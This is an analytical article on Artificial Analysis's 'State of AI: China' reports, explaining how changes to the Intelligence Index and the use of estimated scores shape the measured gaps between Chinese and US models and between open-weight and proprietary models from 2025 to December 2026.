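# Artificial Analysis's "State of AI: China" reports and the measured gap between Chinese and US models

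## What the reports are and how the Intelligence Index scores a model

Artificial Analysis is a company in San Francisco that tests AI models and publishes the results. In 2025 it released two public reports titled *State of AI: China*, which compare language models from Chinese and American labs. The reports compare models by a single score, the Intelligence Index, which is an average over a set of tests. In the second report, Chinese models lagged American ones by less than three months on that measure, and Chinese labs led in open-weight models.

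An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run under the maker's licence. A proprietary model is available only through its maker's products or approved services. In 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two strongest Chinese labs, usually published the weights of their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually did not, so comparisons by country and by licence are easy to confuse. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in the third quarter of 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, the main subject of the first report. The "frontier" of a country or licence type is the highest score any of its models has reached by a given date.

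### The company and its customers

Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive, and George Cameron, the chief product officer, founded Artificial Analysis after working in consulting. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, Hill-Smith traced the idea to a legal research assistant he was building in 2023. He needed to know which model was good enough for each part of it, but hardly anyone was testing models independently. The website launched in January 2024 as a side project, and two years later the company had just over 20 staff. The company says it has now tested more than 500 models, and it also measures the cloud services and chips that run them.

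Artificial Analysis' website is free. The company makes its money from subscriptions, which start at $3,000 a quarter according to the 2025 year-end edition of its *State of AI*, and from custom private benchmarking. It also sells "AI Launch Support", a package of performance metrics, brand assets and validation for companies launching a product. Its customers include AI labs, so it ranks some of the companies that pay it.

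The founders answer that nobody pays to appear on the public site or to do better there. They also described a check on cheating. A lab that offers a private connection for testing could use it to provide a stronger model than the public will get, so Artificial Analysis repeats the tests on the ordinary service, using accounts that don't carry its own name. This check can't stop labs from steering their training towards whatever the popular tests measure, which Hill-Smith thought was the bigger problem. The only remedy he knew was to keep building new tests.

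### The two China editions

The first edition of Artificial Analysis' *State of AI: China* (2025) is dated Q1 2025 and uses stock market values from 31 January. It has charts of the US and Chinese frontiers over time, a ranking of leading models by country, and profiles of twelve Chinese developers (five large technology companies and seven start-ups). Much of the rest covers US export controls, specifically which Nvidia chips could still be exported to China and under which rule, with a table of chip specifications at the back.

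The second edition, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI: China* for Q2 2025, is a "Highlights Report" marked "Preliminary draft". Subscribers could get a fuller version. The public version replaces the export-control slides with a comparison of open-weight models by country and rankings of image and video generators. Its newest DeepSeek model is the R1 update of 28 May 2025, so the figures date from the very end of that month.

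No China edition later than May 2025 appears to be public. Artificial Analysis' list of reports, *Insights*, has only that one, in a version that also includes the general report for the third quarter of 2025. The year-end edition advertises quarterly reports to subscribers, "incl. China report", so the series probably continues behind the paywall. Non-subscribers can use Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a page of live charts that includes the US–China and open-weight comparisons.

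### From test answers to one number

The company runs the model on tests it has chosen, grades the answers, and takes a weighted average of the results. The tests and weights below are from version 5.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October 2026. The number of tasks or questions is in brackets.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
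| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work that ends in finished files (91) | 15% | yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate workflows in business software (657) | 5% | yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer from a long PDF (100) | 5% | no |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in real open-source projects (132) | 15% | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks at a command line (66) | 10% | no |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks at a command line (70) | 15% | no |
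| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems (40) | 10% | yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers (3,000) | 15% | yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer hard reasoning and knowledge questions (1,000) | 10% | no |

The private rows add up to 60%, the share the company says relies on private test sets or held-out answers. Keeping these private matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without being any more capable.

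Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself because labs prompt their models in different ways. Hill-Smith's example was Google, which by his account wrote 32 worked examples for every topic so that Gemini 1.0 Ultra could beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models' results also vary from one attempt to the next. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the method, lists three or five runs for most of the shorter tests and one for the long ones. Hill-Smith said the resulting margin of error for version 3 of the index was plus or minus one point at 95% confidence. That margin covers random variation between runs but not the choice of tests.

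The effort setting, which users can change, affects a model's score far more than chance does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which led version 5 at its launch, scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a talk from June 2026, Cameron said one full run of a frontier model costs over $4,000.

The grading method depends on the test. Code has to pass a test suite. For open answers, another language model compares the response with the correct one or marks it against a list of criteria, so the choice of grading model can affect the score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of these checks to a more capable model. Most scores shifted by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7 points.

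The Index is then the weighted sum of the test scores, $\sum_i w_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on CritPt and 68% on HLE-Diamond. Multiplied by their weights, these scores contribute 6.9 + 8.85 + 6.1 + 6.8, or about 28.7 points. Those four tests hold half the total weight, and the other five contribute the remaining 29 or so of the model's 58 points.

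Ten more points on FrontierCode would therefore add 1.5 points to the Index, while ten more on GDP.pdf would add only 0.5. The weights reflect the company's judgement of what matters, and different weights would change the gaps between models. The tests are mostly text and in English, so a model's skill in Chinese hardly affects its score.

### Why R1 fell from 89 to 60

The recipe was much simpler in early 2025, and it has changed often.

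| Version | Tests |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 China report (4 tests) | MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, HumanEval |
| Q2 2025 China report (7) | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME, MATH-500 |
| v3, in use at the end of 2025 (10) | As in the Q2 2025 report, but without MATH-500 and with the 2025 edition of AIME, plus IFBench, AA-LCR, Terminal-Bench Hard and 𝜏²-Bench Telecom |
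| v4.0, January 2026 (10) | As v3, but with GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt in place of MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench |
| v5.0, October 2026 (9) | The nine listed above |

The first four are question-and-answer tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and mathematics, plus HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. None of them remains in version 5. Hill-Smith said this was because even fairly small models now get nearly everything right on the early tests. The newer versions focus more on agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. Small revisions also come quickly. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists version 4.2 on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 three days later.

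The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 89 points in the first China edition but 60 in the second, a few months later, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index. It had swapped MMLU for a harder version, dropped HumanEval, and added Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard expert questions), a mathematics competition and two coding tests.

Subtracting a fixed number, such as 29, does not convert scores from one version of the Index to another, because the drop varies by model. DeepSeek V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, fell 33 points, from 79 to 46, while MiniMax-Text-01, from the start-up MiniMax, fell 36, from 76 to 40. The order of models can also change. StepFun's Step-2 (Step-2-16k in the first edition) led V3 by 82 to 79 in the first edition but trails it by 44 to 46 in the second. A point gap is therefore meaningful only within one version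 of the Index, and it is a mistake to compare R1's 89 with a 2026 model's 58. The charts inside each China edition avoid this particular problem because all the models in them are scored on the same version.

### Estimated scores

The company started from the view that labs' own figures are not comparable, but it still used them in both China editions. A footnote in the first edition marks some scores as "Estimated based on company claims and comparable results where available". In that edition's chart of models by Chinese labs, 12 of the 18 Chinese entries carry this mark. R1 ranks first with a measured score, but the next three scores are estimates: Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 at 87, StepFun's Step-R-mini at 84 and Baichuan's M1-Preview at 83. The marking is also inconsistent between the chart and the company profiles. Alibaba's QwQ is marked only in the profiles, and Tencent's Hunyuan Large only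 in the chart.

One of the American scores is also an estimate, and it matters more. OpenAI had announced o3 but not released it, so Artificial Analysis scaled up the measured score of the earlier o1, without giving the factor. The result was 94, the top score in the report. The best US model with a measured score was o1, at 90. The American lead over R1 was therefore five points with the o3 estimate and one point without it, and one point is within the margin that Hill-Smith later gave for a measured score.

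Lower down the ranking, the order of an estimated model and a measured one is close to meaningless when only a few points separate them. The estimate may well be too high, because labs have an incentive to report their best run, but the report gives readers no way to check. The second edition has the same weakness in milder form. Seven of the 12 Chinese models in its main ranking have estimated scores, but DeepSeek's updated R1, the highest-scoring Chinese model at 68, was measured, so the comparison at the top doesn't depend on company claims. The line charts over time are harder to judge because they note only that "some results were estimated", without showing which.

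### The Progress Index

Changing the tests keeps the Intelligence Index useful for ranking current models, but makes its scores unreliable for tracking progress over time. The Substack writer datamager noticed that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though the best models had advanced from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

Keeping the old tests would not have helped. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test separates models only in its middle range, since models of very different ability can all score near 100% on an easy test or near zero on a hard one. Some of this may already have affected the first China edition, where o3, o1 and R1 sit within five points of each other near the top of a 100-point scale. Running every old model on every new test would be expensive, and many of the results would be close to zero. In practice the coverage is thin.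 In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka matched 87 models in a gallery of model designs to pages on the company's site, and only 15 had a version 5.0 total.

Artificial Analysis launched a second score alongside version 5 to get round this. The Progress Index places models of different dates on one continuous scale, using item response theory. The method comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it in describing a similar index, it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. The idea is to estimate two things at once, how capable each model is and how difficult each test is. In a common form of the theory, a model of capability $C$ facing a test of difficulty $D$ has an expected score of

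$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones.

As a made-up example with $a = 1$, suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and a new one has difficulty 3. An older model of capability 1 gets 73% on the old test, and a newer model of capability 3 gets 50% on the new test. The older model has the higher raw score. But if some other models took both tests and did far worse on the new one, the fit attributes the low scores to the test's difficulty and places the newer model two units ahead. If few models have taken both the old tests and the new ones, any comparison between the two periods is weak.

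The company now uses the Progress Index for its charts over time, by country and by licence, and keeps the Intelligence Index for ranking current models. Progress Index scores can go above 100. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a top score of 368 on 3 December 2026. A 30-point difference has no obvious meaning by itself. It is easier to interpret as a time lag, which is the time since the leading group first reached the trailing group's current score.

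## How far Chinese models trail the US frontier

In both China editions, Artificial Analysis plots each model by launch date and Intelligence Index score, then draws one frontier line for the US and one for China. Each line stays flat until a lab in that country releases a higher-scoring model.

The point gap is the vertical distance between the US and Chinese lines on a given date, and the time lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given score. A new US model widens the point gap on the day it comes out, but it doesn't change how long the last Chinese model took to catch up with an older US model.

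This difference matters in the first edition because the five-point US lead over R1 rests on o3's estimated score. The time lag depends only on when a US model first reached R1's score of 89. The first to do so was o1, which scored 90 and came out in December 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, dates R1 to 20 January 2025, so the lag was under two months. Artificial Analysis concluded that Chinese labs were "no longer laggards", under the heading "Potential leader in 2025".

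### Testing "less than three months"

The second edition's headline claim is that the US lead has shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. Release dates support the under-three-month figure. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 68 on 28 May 2025, which Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025) describes as equal to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford HAI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March, 64 days earlier. Google also updated that model in early May, and if the 68 belongs to the update, the first US models to reach the score were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, which makes the lag 42 days.

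The "more than a year" is harder to check, because the chart labels its early points with model names but not scores.

The headline figure of "less than three months" also depends heavily on when it was measured. On 27 May the best Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking (whose score was estimated), scored 62, the same as o1, which was by then more than five months old. In one day, DeepSeek's update cut the lag from over five months to about two. Artificial Analysis took its figures just afterwards, when the lag was near its shortest and would have started growing again the next day.

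The second edition is inconsistent about which US model led. Its commentary describes o3 as the most intelligent model overall, but the top bar of its ranking chart, at 70, is labeled o4-mini (high). The announcement of the R1 update also gives o3 a score of 70, so the two were probably tied and the chart shows only one of them. OpenAI released both on the same day, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the two-point gap or the lag.

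### Images and video

Artificial Analysis ranks image and video generators by votes. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the company turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is $d$ points ahead should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

In the second China edition, OpenAI's GPT-4o led ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 by four points in text-to-image, equivalent to winning about 50.6% of comparisons. The gap was larger in text-to-video, where Google's Veo 3 scored 1,247 and the runner-up scored 1,113, equivalent to Veo 3 winning about 68% of comparisons.

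That lead was gone within months. In the Q3 2025 *State of AI*, Artificial Analysis ranked Kling 2.5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, first in both text-to-video and image-to-video, and only two of the top ten image-to-video models were Western. China and the US were still even in images, with ByteDance ahead in generation and Google in editing. By the end of the year the American company Runway had the top video model, and Artificial Analysis considered the two countries level in both categories.

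### From one point to eighteen

For language models, the public record after May 2025 consists of the general reports and the company's articles about new models. In the Q3 2025 report, which uses version 3 of the Index, GPT-5 scores 68, xAI's Grok 4 scores 65, and US models hold the top seven places. The founders wrote in the same report that more than a dozen other labs, mostly Chinese, were "mere months behind". These findings are consistent, since a country can hold every top place with a lead of only a few months.

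In November the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 67. Only GPT-5, released in August, scored higher, so the best Chinese model was one point and about three months behind the US frontier. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) lists two other Chinese models with lower scores, MiniMax-M2 at 61 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 57.

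The year-end edition, by contrast, describes a "significant gap" between the leading US labs and everyone else. (One slide names those labs as OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, while others list Google instead of xAI.) This edition uses version 4.0 of the Index. When that version launched in January 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 42, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. But between November and January, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models and Artificial Analysis had replaced three tests, so these scores can't show how much each change affected the measured gap.

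The gap narrowed again in the spring. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that on 20 April Moonshot's new model scored 54, three points behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were tied at 57. Ten days later the gap had widened to six points because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

Moonshot's next major release was Kimi K3 in July, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) scores at 57. A further-trained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* scores it at 55 on version 4.3 of the Index and ranks it fourth overall. K3's 57 came from an earlier version of the Index, so the lower score doesn't mean the new model is weaker. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6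 Astra, which scored 53 according to Song's *키미 K3.1 프로* (2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree.

Four days later Artificial Analysis switched to version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, so the Chinese model went from leading by 2 points to trailing by 11. Kimi's gap to the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12.

| Date | Index version | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
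|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 4 tests | o3, 94 (estimate); o1, 90 | R1, 89 | 5 or 1 |
| May 2025 | 7 tests | o3 and o4-mini, 70 | R1 (May), 68 | 2 |
| November 2025 | v3 | GPT-5, 68 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 67 | 1 |
| January 2026 | v4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| 20 April 2026 | v4 | three labs, 57 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 3 |
| 30 April 2026 | v4 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
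| 23 October 2026 | v4.3 | about 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October 2026 | v5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| 6 December 2026 | v5.0.2 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The December figures come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the top Chinese model but ranked only twelfth. The gap had grown by 15 points in about six weeks. The new tests accounted for nine of those points, and new models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, accounted for the other six.

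### Why the new tests widened the gap

Qi thinks the new version is fairer. On this view, a model should now be judged on whether it can write complicated software, work alone for long stretches and solve hard scientific problems, and the older tests didn't measure these abilities well enough to show how far Chinese models trailed. Alternatively, the gap may largely reflect which tests Artificial Analysis picked and how it weighted them.

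Each test's contribution to the 12-point gap is the difference between Claude Opus 5.5's and Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores, multiplied by the test's weight. Artificial Analysis published enough scores to calculate this for four of the nine tests. On FrontierCode, Kimi scored at most 28%, because that was the best score by an open-weight model and Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
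|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These add up to at least 11 of the 12 points. The other five tests hold half the weight but together add roughly one point at most. On one of the five, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of all the models measured. So the Chinese model is about level with the US leader on half the Index and a long way behind on science, expert knowledge and changes to real software projects.

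The size of the gap depends on the choice of tests. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are new in version 5, account for more than half of it. Without them, and with the other seven tests scaled up to make up their share of the index, the gap would be at most about eight points. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work. In April, it had singled out the progress of Moonshot's previous generation on that test.

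Some of the widening comes from removing easy questions. The version of CritPt in the Index leaves out 30 of the 70 physics questions because seven frontier models solved them on every attempt. If Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would both get all 30 right, their scores on the full 70 would be about 78% and 69%, a gap of 9 points, compared with 16 on the harder 40. Leaving out the easy questions magnifies the differences between models, which is useful for ranking them but means that a bigger gap on a new version isn't evidence that anyone has fallen behind.

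Stretching can't explain the whole change, though, because it would keep the models in the same order. GPT-6 Astra went from two points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro to 11 points ahead, which can only happen if the new mix of tests rewards different abilities.

There is only weak evidence that Chinese models trail because their labs train towards public tests and the models then do badly on secret questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's largest deficits are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. On AA-Briefcase, which is fully private, Artificial Analysis gave its predecessor, Kimi K3, an Elo rating of 1,543 in July, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

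On balance, Qi is right that the weakness is real. A model that comes first on general command-line tasks but scores little more than half as high as the leader on scientific ones has a specific shortcoming, which the old version of the Index mostly missed. The size of the gap is much less certain because it depends on how much one company, Artificial Analysis, thinks science and coding should count. The gap was three points under its earlier view and twelve under its current one.

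The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a larger gap in the spring. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, at roughly the level of GPT-5, with the largest shortfalls in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. The Decoder contrasted this with Artificial Analysis' chart, where the gap looked fairly steady. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. CAISI considered V4 the most capable Chinese model to date, but it scored 52 on the Index, below Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro.

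### Percentages from other leaderboards

Stanford HAI says the gap has "effectively closed", putting the US lead at 2.7% in March 2026, up from 0.4% in February 2025. These widely quoted figures are based on scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top US model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

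By the Elo formula above, the 39-point gap between them means that people should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Expressing the US lead as 2.7% is not meaningful, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. Votes also measure which answer people like, which may have little to do with hard scientific work, and Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that labs can tune their models to do well on Arena.

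The other figure is from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports its estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The 3% figure that circulated in October is also Bloomberg Intelligence's, as China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) shows. The Chinese news site Guancha's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the scores behind it. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or just under 3% of the higher score.

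Within the month, a new result showed how much the measured gap depends on the test. An October update of V4.1 Flash scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 26 points, or 45%, below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind. His estimate and the 3% gap are separate findings, because a percentage of a score can't be converted into a time without knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best LiveBench score rises by two points a month, a gap of 2.3 points is about five weeks of progress, but at half a point a month it is about four and a half months. Scores usually rise more slowly as a test nears its maximum, so a small gap there can mean a long delay.

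The Intelligence Index has the same problem. A two-point gap in May 2025 corresponded to a lag of about two months, and a one-point gap that November to about three. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on version 5 of the index, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an earlier US model within 93 days on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparisons over time. That is again about three months, although the point gap was twelve times as large as in November 2025. If the 93 days run up to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October, the lag had grown to about four and a half months by early December, since no Chinese lab had yet released a higher-scoring model.

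## Which country leads in open-weight models, and how far they trail proprietary ones

The phrase "open-weights gap" can mean the gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight models, or between the best open-weight model from any country and the best proprietary one. China has led in open-weight models since November 2024, except for about three months in 2025. Proprietary models have stayed ahead of open-weight ones throughout, and major open-weight releases have usually trailed them by two to six months.

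### How China took the lead

In its second "State of AI: China" report, Artificial Analysis dates China's lead in open-weight models to November 2024, when Alibaba's QwQ 32B Preview overtook Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Llama's 405 billion. It probably scored higher because it was a reasoning model and Llama was not, since the mathematics and science questions in the Index reward working through intermediate steps. DeepSeek's R1 then strengthened China's lead in January 2025.

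By the end of May 2025, the size of China's lead depended on the type of model. Among open-weight reasoning models, R1's May update scored 68, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 62 and the January R1 scored 60, while no American model scored above 61. The most advanced American one, Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, was a reworked version of the Llama model that QwQ had passed six months earlier.

Among non-reasoning models, the two countries were almost level. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 53 (or 52 in an earlier table in the same report), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 51.

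Artificial Analysis attributes China's lead in open-weight models to release policy, since the top Chinese labs often publish their flagship weights and the top US labs generally don't. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also kept their best models proprietary, but none of those scored above Qwen3's 62, so China's best open-weight model was also its best model overall. The best American open-weight models came from Nvidia and Meta, which were not the strongest US labs. Because the open-weight ranking depends on which labs publish their weights as well as on ability, R1 could lead every American open-weight model by at least seven points while trailing OpenAI's proprietary models by two.

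### Three months of American leadership

If release policy explains the Chinese lead, a single release by a top US lab could end it. That happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) ranked it first among open-weight models, with a score of 61 on version 3 of the Index, four points above the best models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

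China regained the lead in early November. MiniMax-M2 had just matched OpenAI's model at 61 when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 67 according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025). Moonshot's model has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as OpenAI's.

Since then the lead has passed from one Chinese lab to another. The table lists the models that Artificial Analysis ranked first among open-weight models, or expected to rank first once their weights were released.

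| Date | Model | Developer | Score | Index version | Weights at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | R1 (May) | DeepSeek | 68 | 7 tests | released |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 61 | v3 | released |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 67 | v3 | released |
| January 2026 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 42 | v4.0 | released |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (tied with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro) | Moonshot | 54 | v4.0 | released |
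| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | v4.1 | released |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | v4.1 | promised |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 55 | v4.3 | promised |
| 27 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | v5.0 | promised |

Two other models held the lead for shorter periods between GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.6. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2.5 first on 27 January and estimated that it would beat GLM-4.7 in 66% of comparisons on GDPval-AA, the test of office work (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai then retook the lead with GLM-5. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) dates GLM-5 to February.

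The leading open-weight score fell from 54 in April to 51 in June because the index changed version. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6, the previous leader, at 43 on version 4.1, eight points below GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell from 52 to 44 in the same change.

Newer tests can change which model ranks as the past leader. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis looked back a year and named DeepSeek's V3 update the best open-weight model of that time, with 22 points on version 4 of its tests. In the May 2025 report, the January R1 had scored 60 and the V3 update 53. China leads either way because both models are DeepSeek's, but R1's role in consolidating that lead depends on which tests are used.

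By 30 April 2026, American labs had fallen well behind in open-weight models, and the top ten were all Chinese. The best two from other countries were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The three leading Chinese models had between 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with Gemma's 31 billion. Google had stronger models than Gemma but kept them proprietary.

### Promised weights and released weights

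In the second half of 2026, Chinese labs began to offer new models through their own paid services first and publish the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that K3 would lead open-weight models once its weights were available.

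Z.ai did the same in August with GLM-5.3, which scored 60 on the Index. SemiAnalysis quotes the company as promising the weights "soon in two weeks".

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it was not yet open-weight but that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* already described it as an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis labelled it proprietary on its model page, but ranked it as the top open-weight model, with a note about the missing weights, when it launched version 5 on 27 October.

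The size of the gap depends heavily on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not publicly downloadable, counts as open-weight. If it does, the best open-weight score on version 5 was 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Among models whose weights anyone could download, the best score was 32, shared by GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below even Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work at a command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and V4.1 Flash 13%.

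The correct gap on launch day was 26 points, because an open-weight model is one that people can download and Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Raschka records that it released them on 4 November, and from then on 46 was a legitimate open-weight score. The model was counted only eight days early, but those were the eight days after version 5 launched, when the 12-point figure was news.

### The lag in days

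To compare releases from different years, Raschka used the Progress Index and measured the distance between open-weight and proprietary models in days. For each major open-weight release, he took the day the weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high:

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{weights}} - t_{\text{first match}}$$

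Several flagship open-weight models trailed proprietary ones by roughly two to six months at launch. Subtracting each model's lag from its release date gives the date a proprietary model first reached the same level, and usually identifies that proprietary model.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | First proprietary match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 (GPT-4o) |
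| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 (probably GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |

The lags show no obvious trend. The two shortest are more than two years apart, and the longest is the most recent. Five selected releases are also too few to establish one.

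The choice of start and end dates matters when the lags are this short. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score. The lag was 64 days for anyone wanting to run the model on their own hardware.

The widely quoted figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the lag on 3 December. The count rises by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The lag in early December was therefore about three months, whereas it would have reached four and a half months by then if the 93 days had ended at the October launch.

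Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Because his figures compare only models the public could use, they can't show how far apart the labs were in their research.

### Why R1's lag is 46 days or 130

R1's 130-day lag on the Progress Index dates from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, so o1-preview scored at least as high as R1 on that index. But on the four-test Index in the first China edition, the first American model to reach R1's score was the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. That makes the lag 46 days.

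The two results differ by 84 days because the Progress Index and the four-test Index rank o1-preview and R1 in opposite orders. The difference in scores behind this could be very small, because the proprietary frontier rises in steps. The lag is 130 days if R1 scores just below o1-preview, but drops sharply if R1 scores just above it, because R1 is then matched to a later model. A one-point error in a score can therefore change the lag by months.

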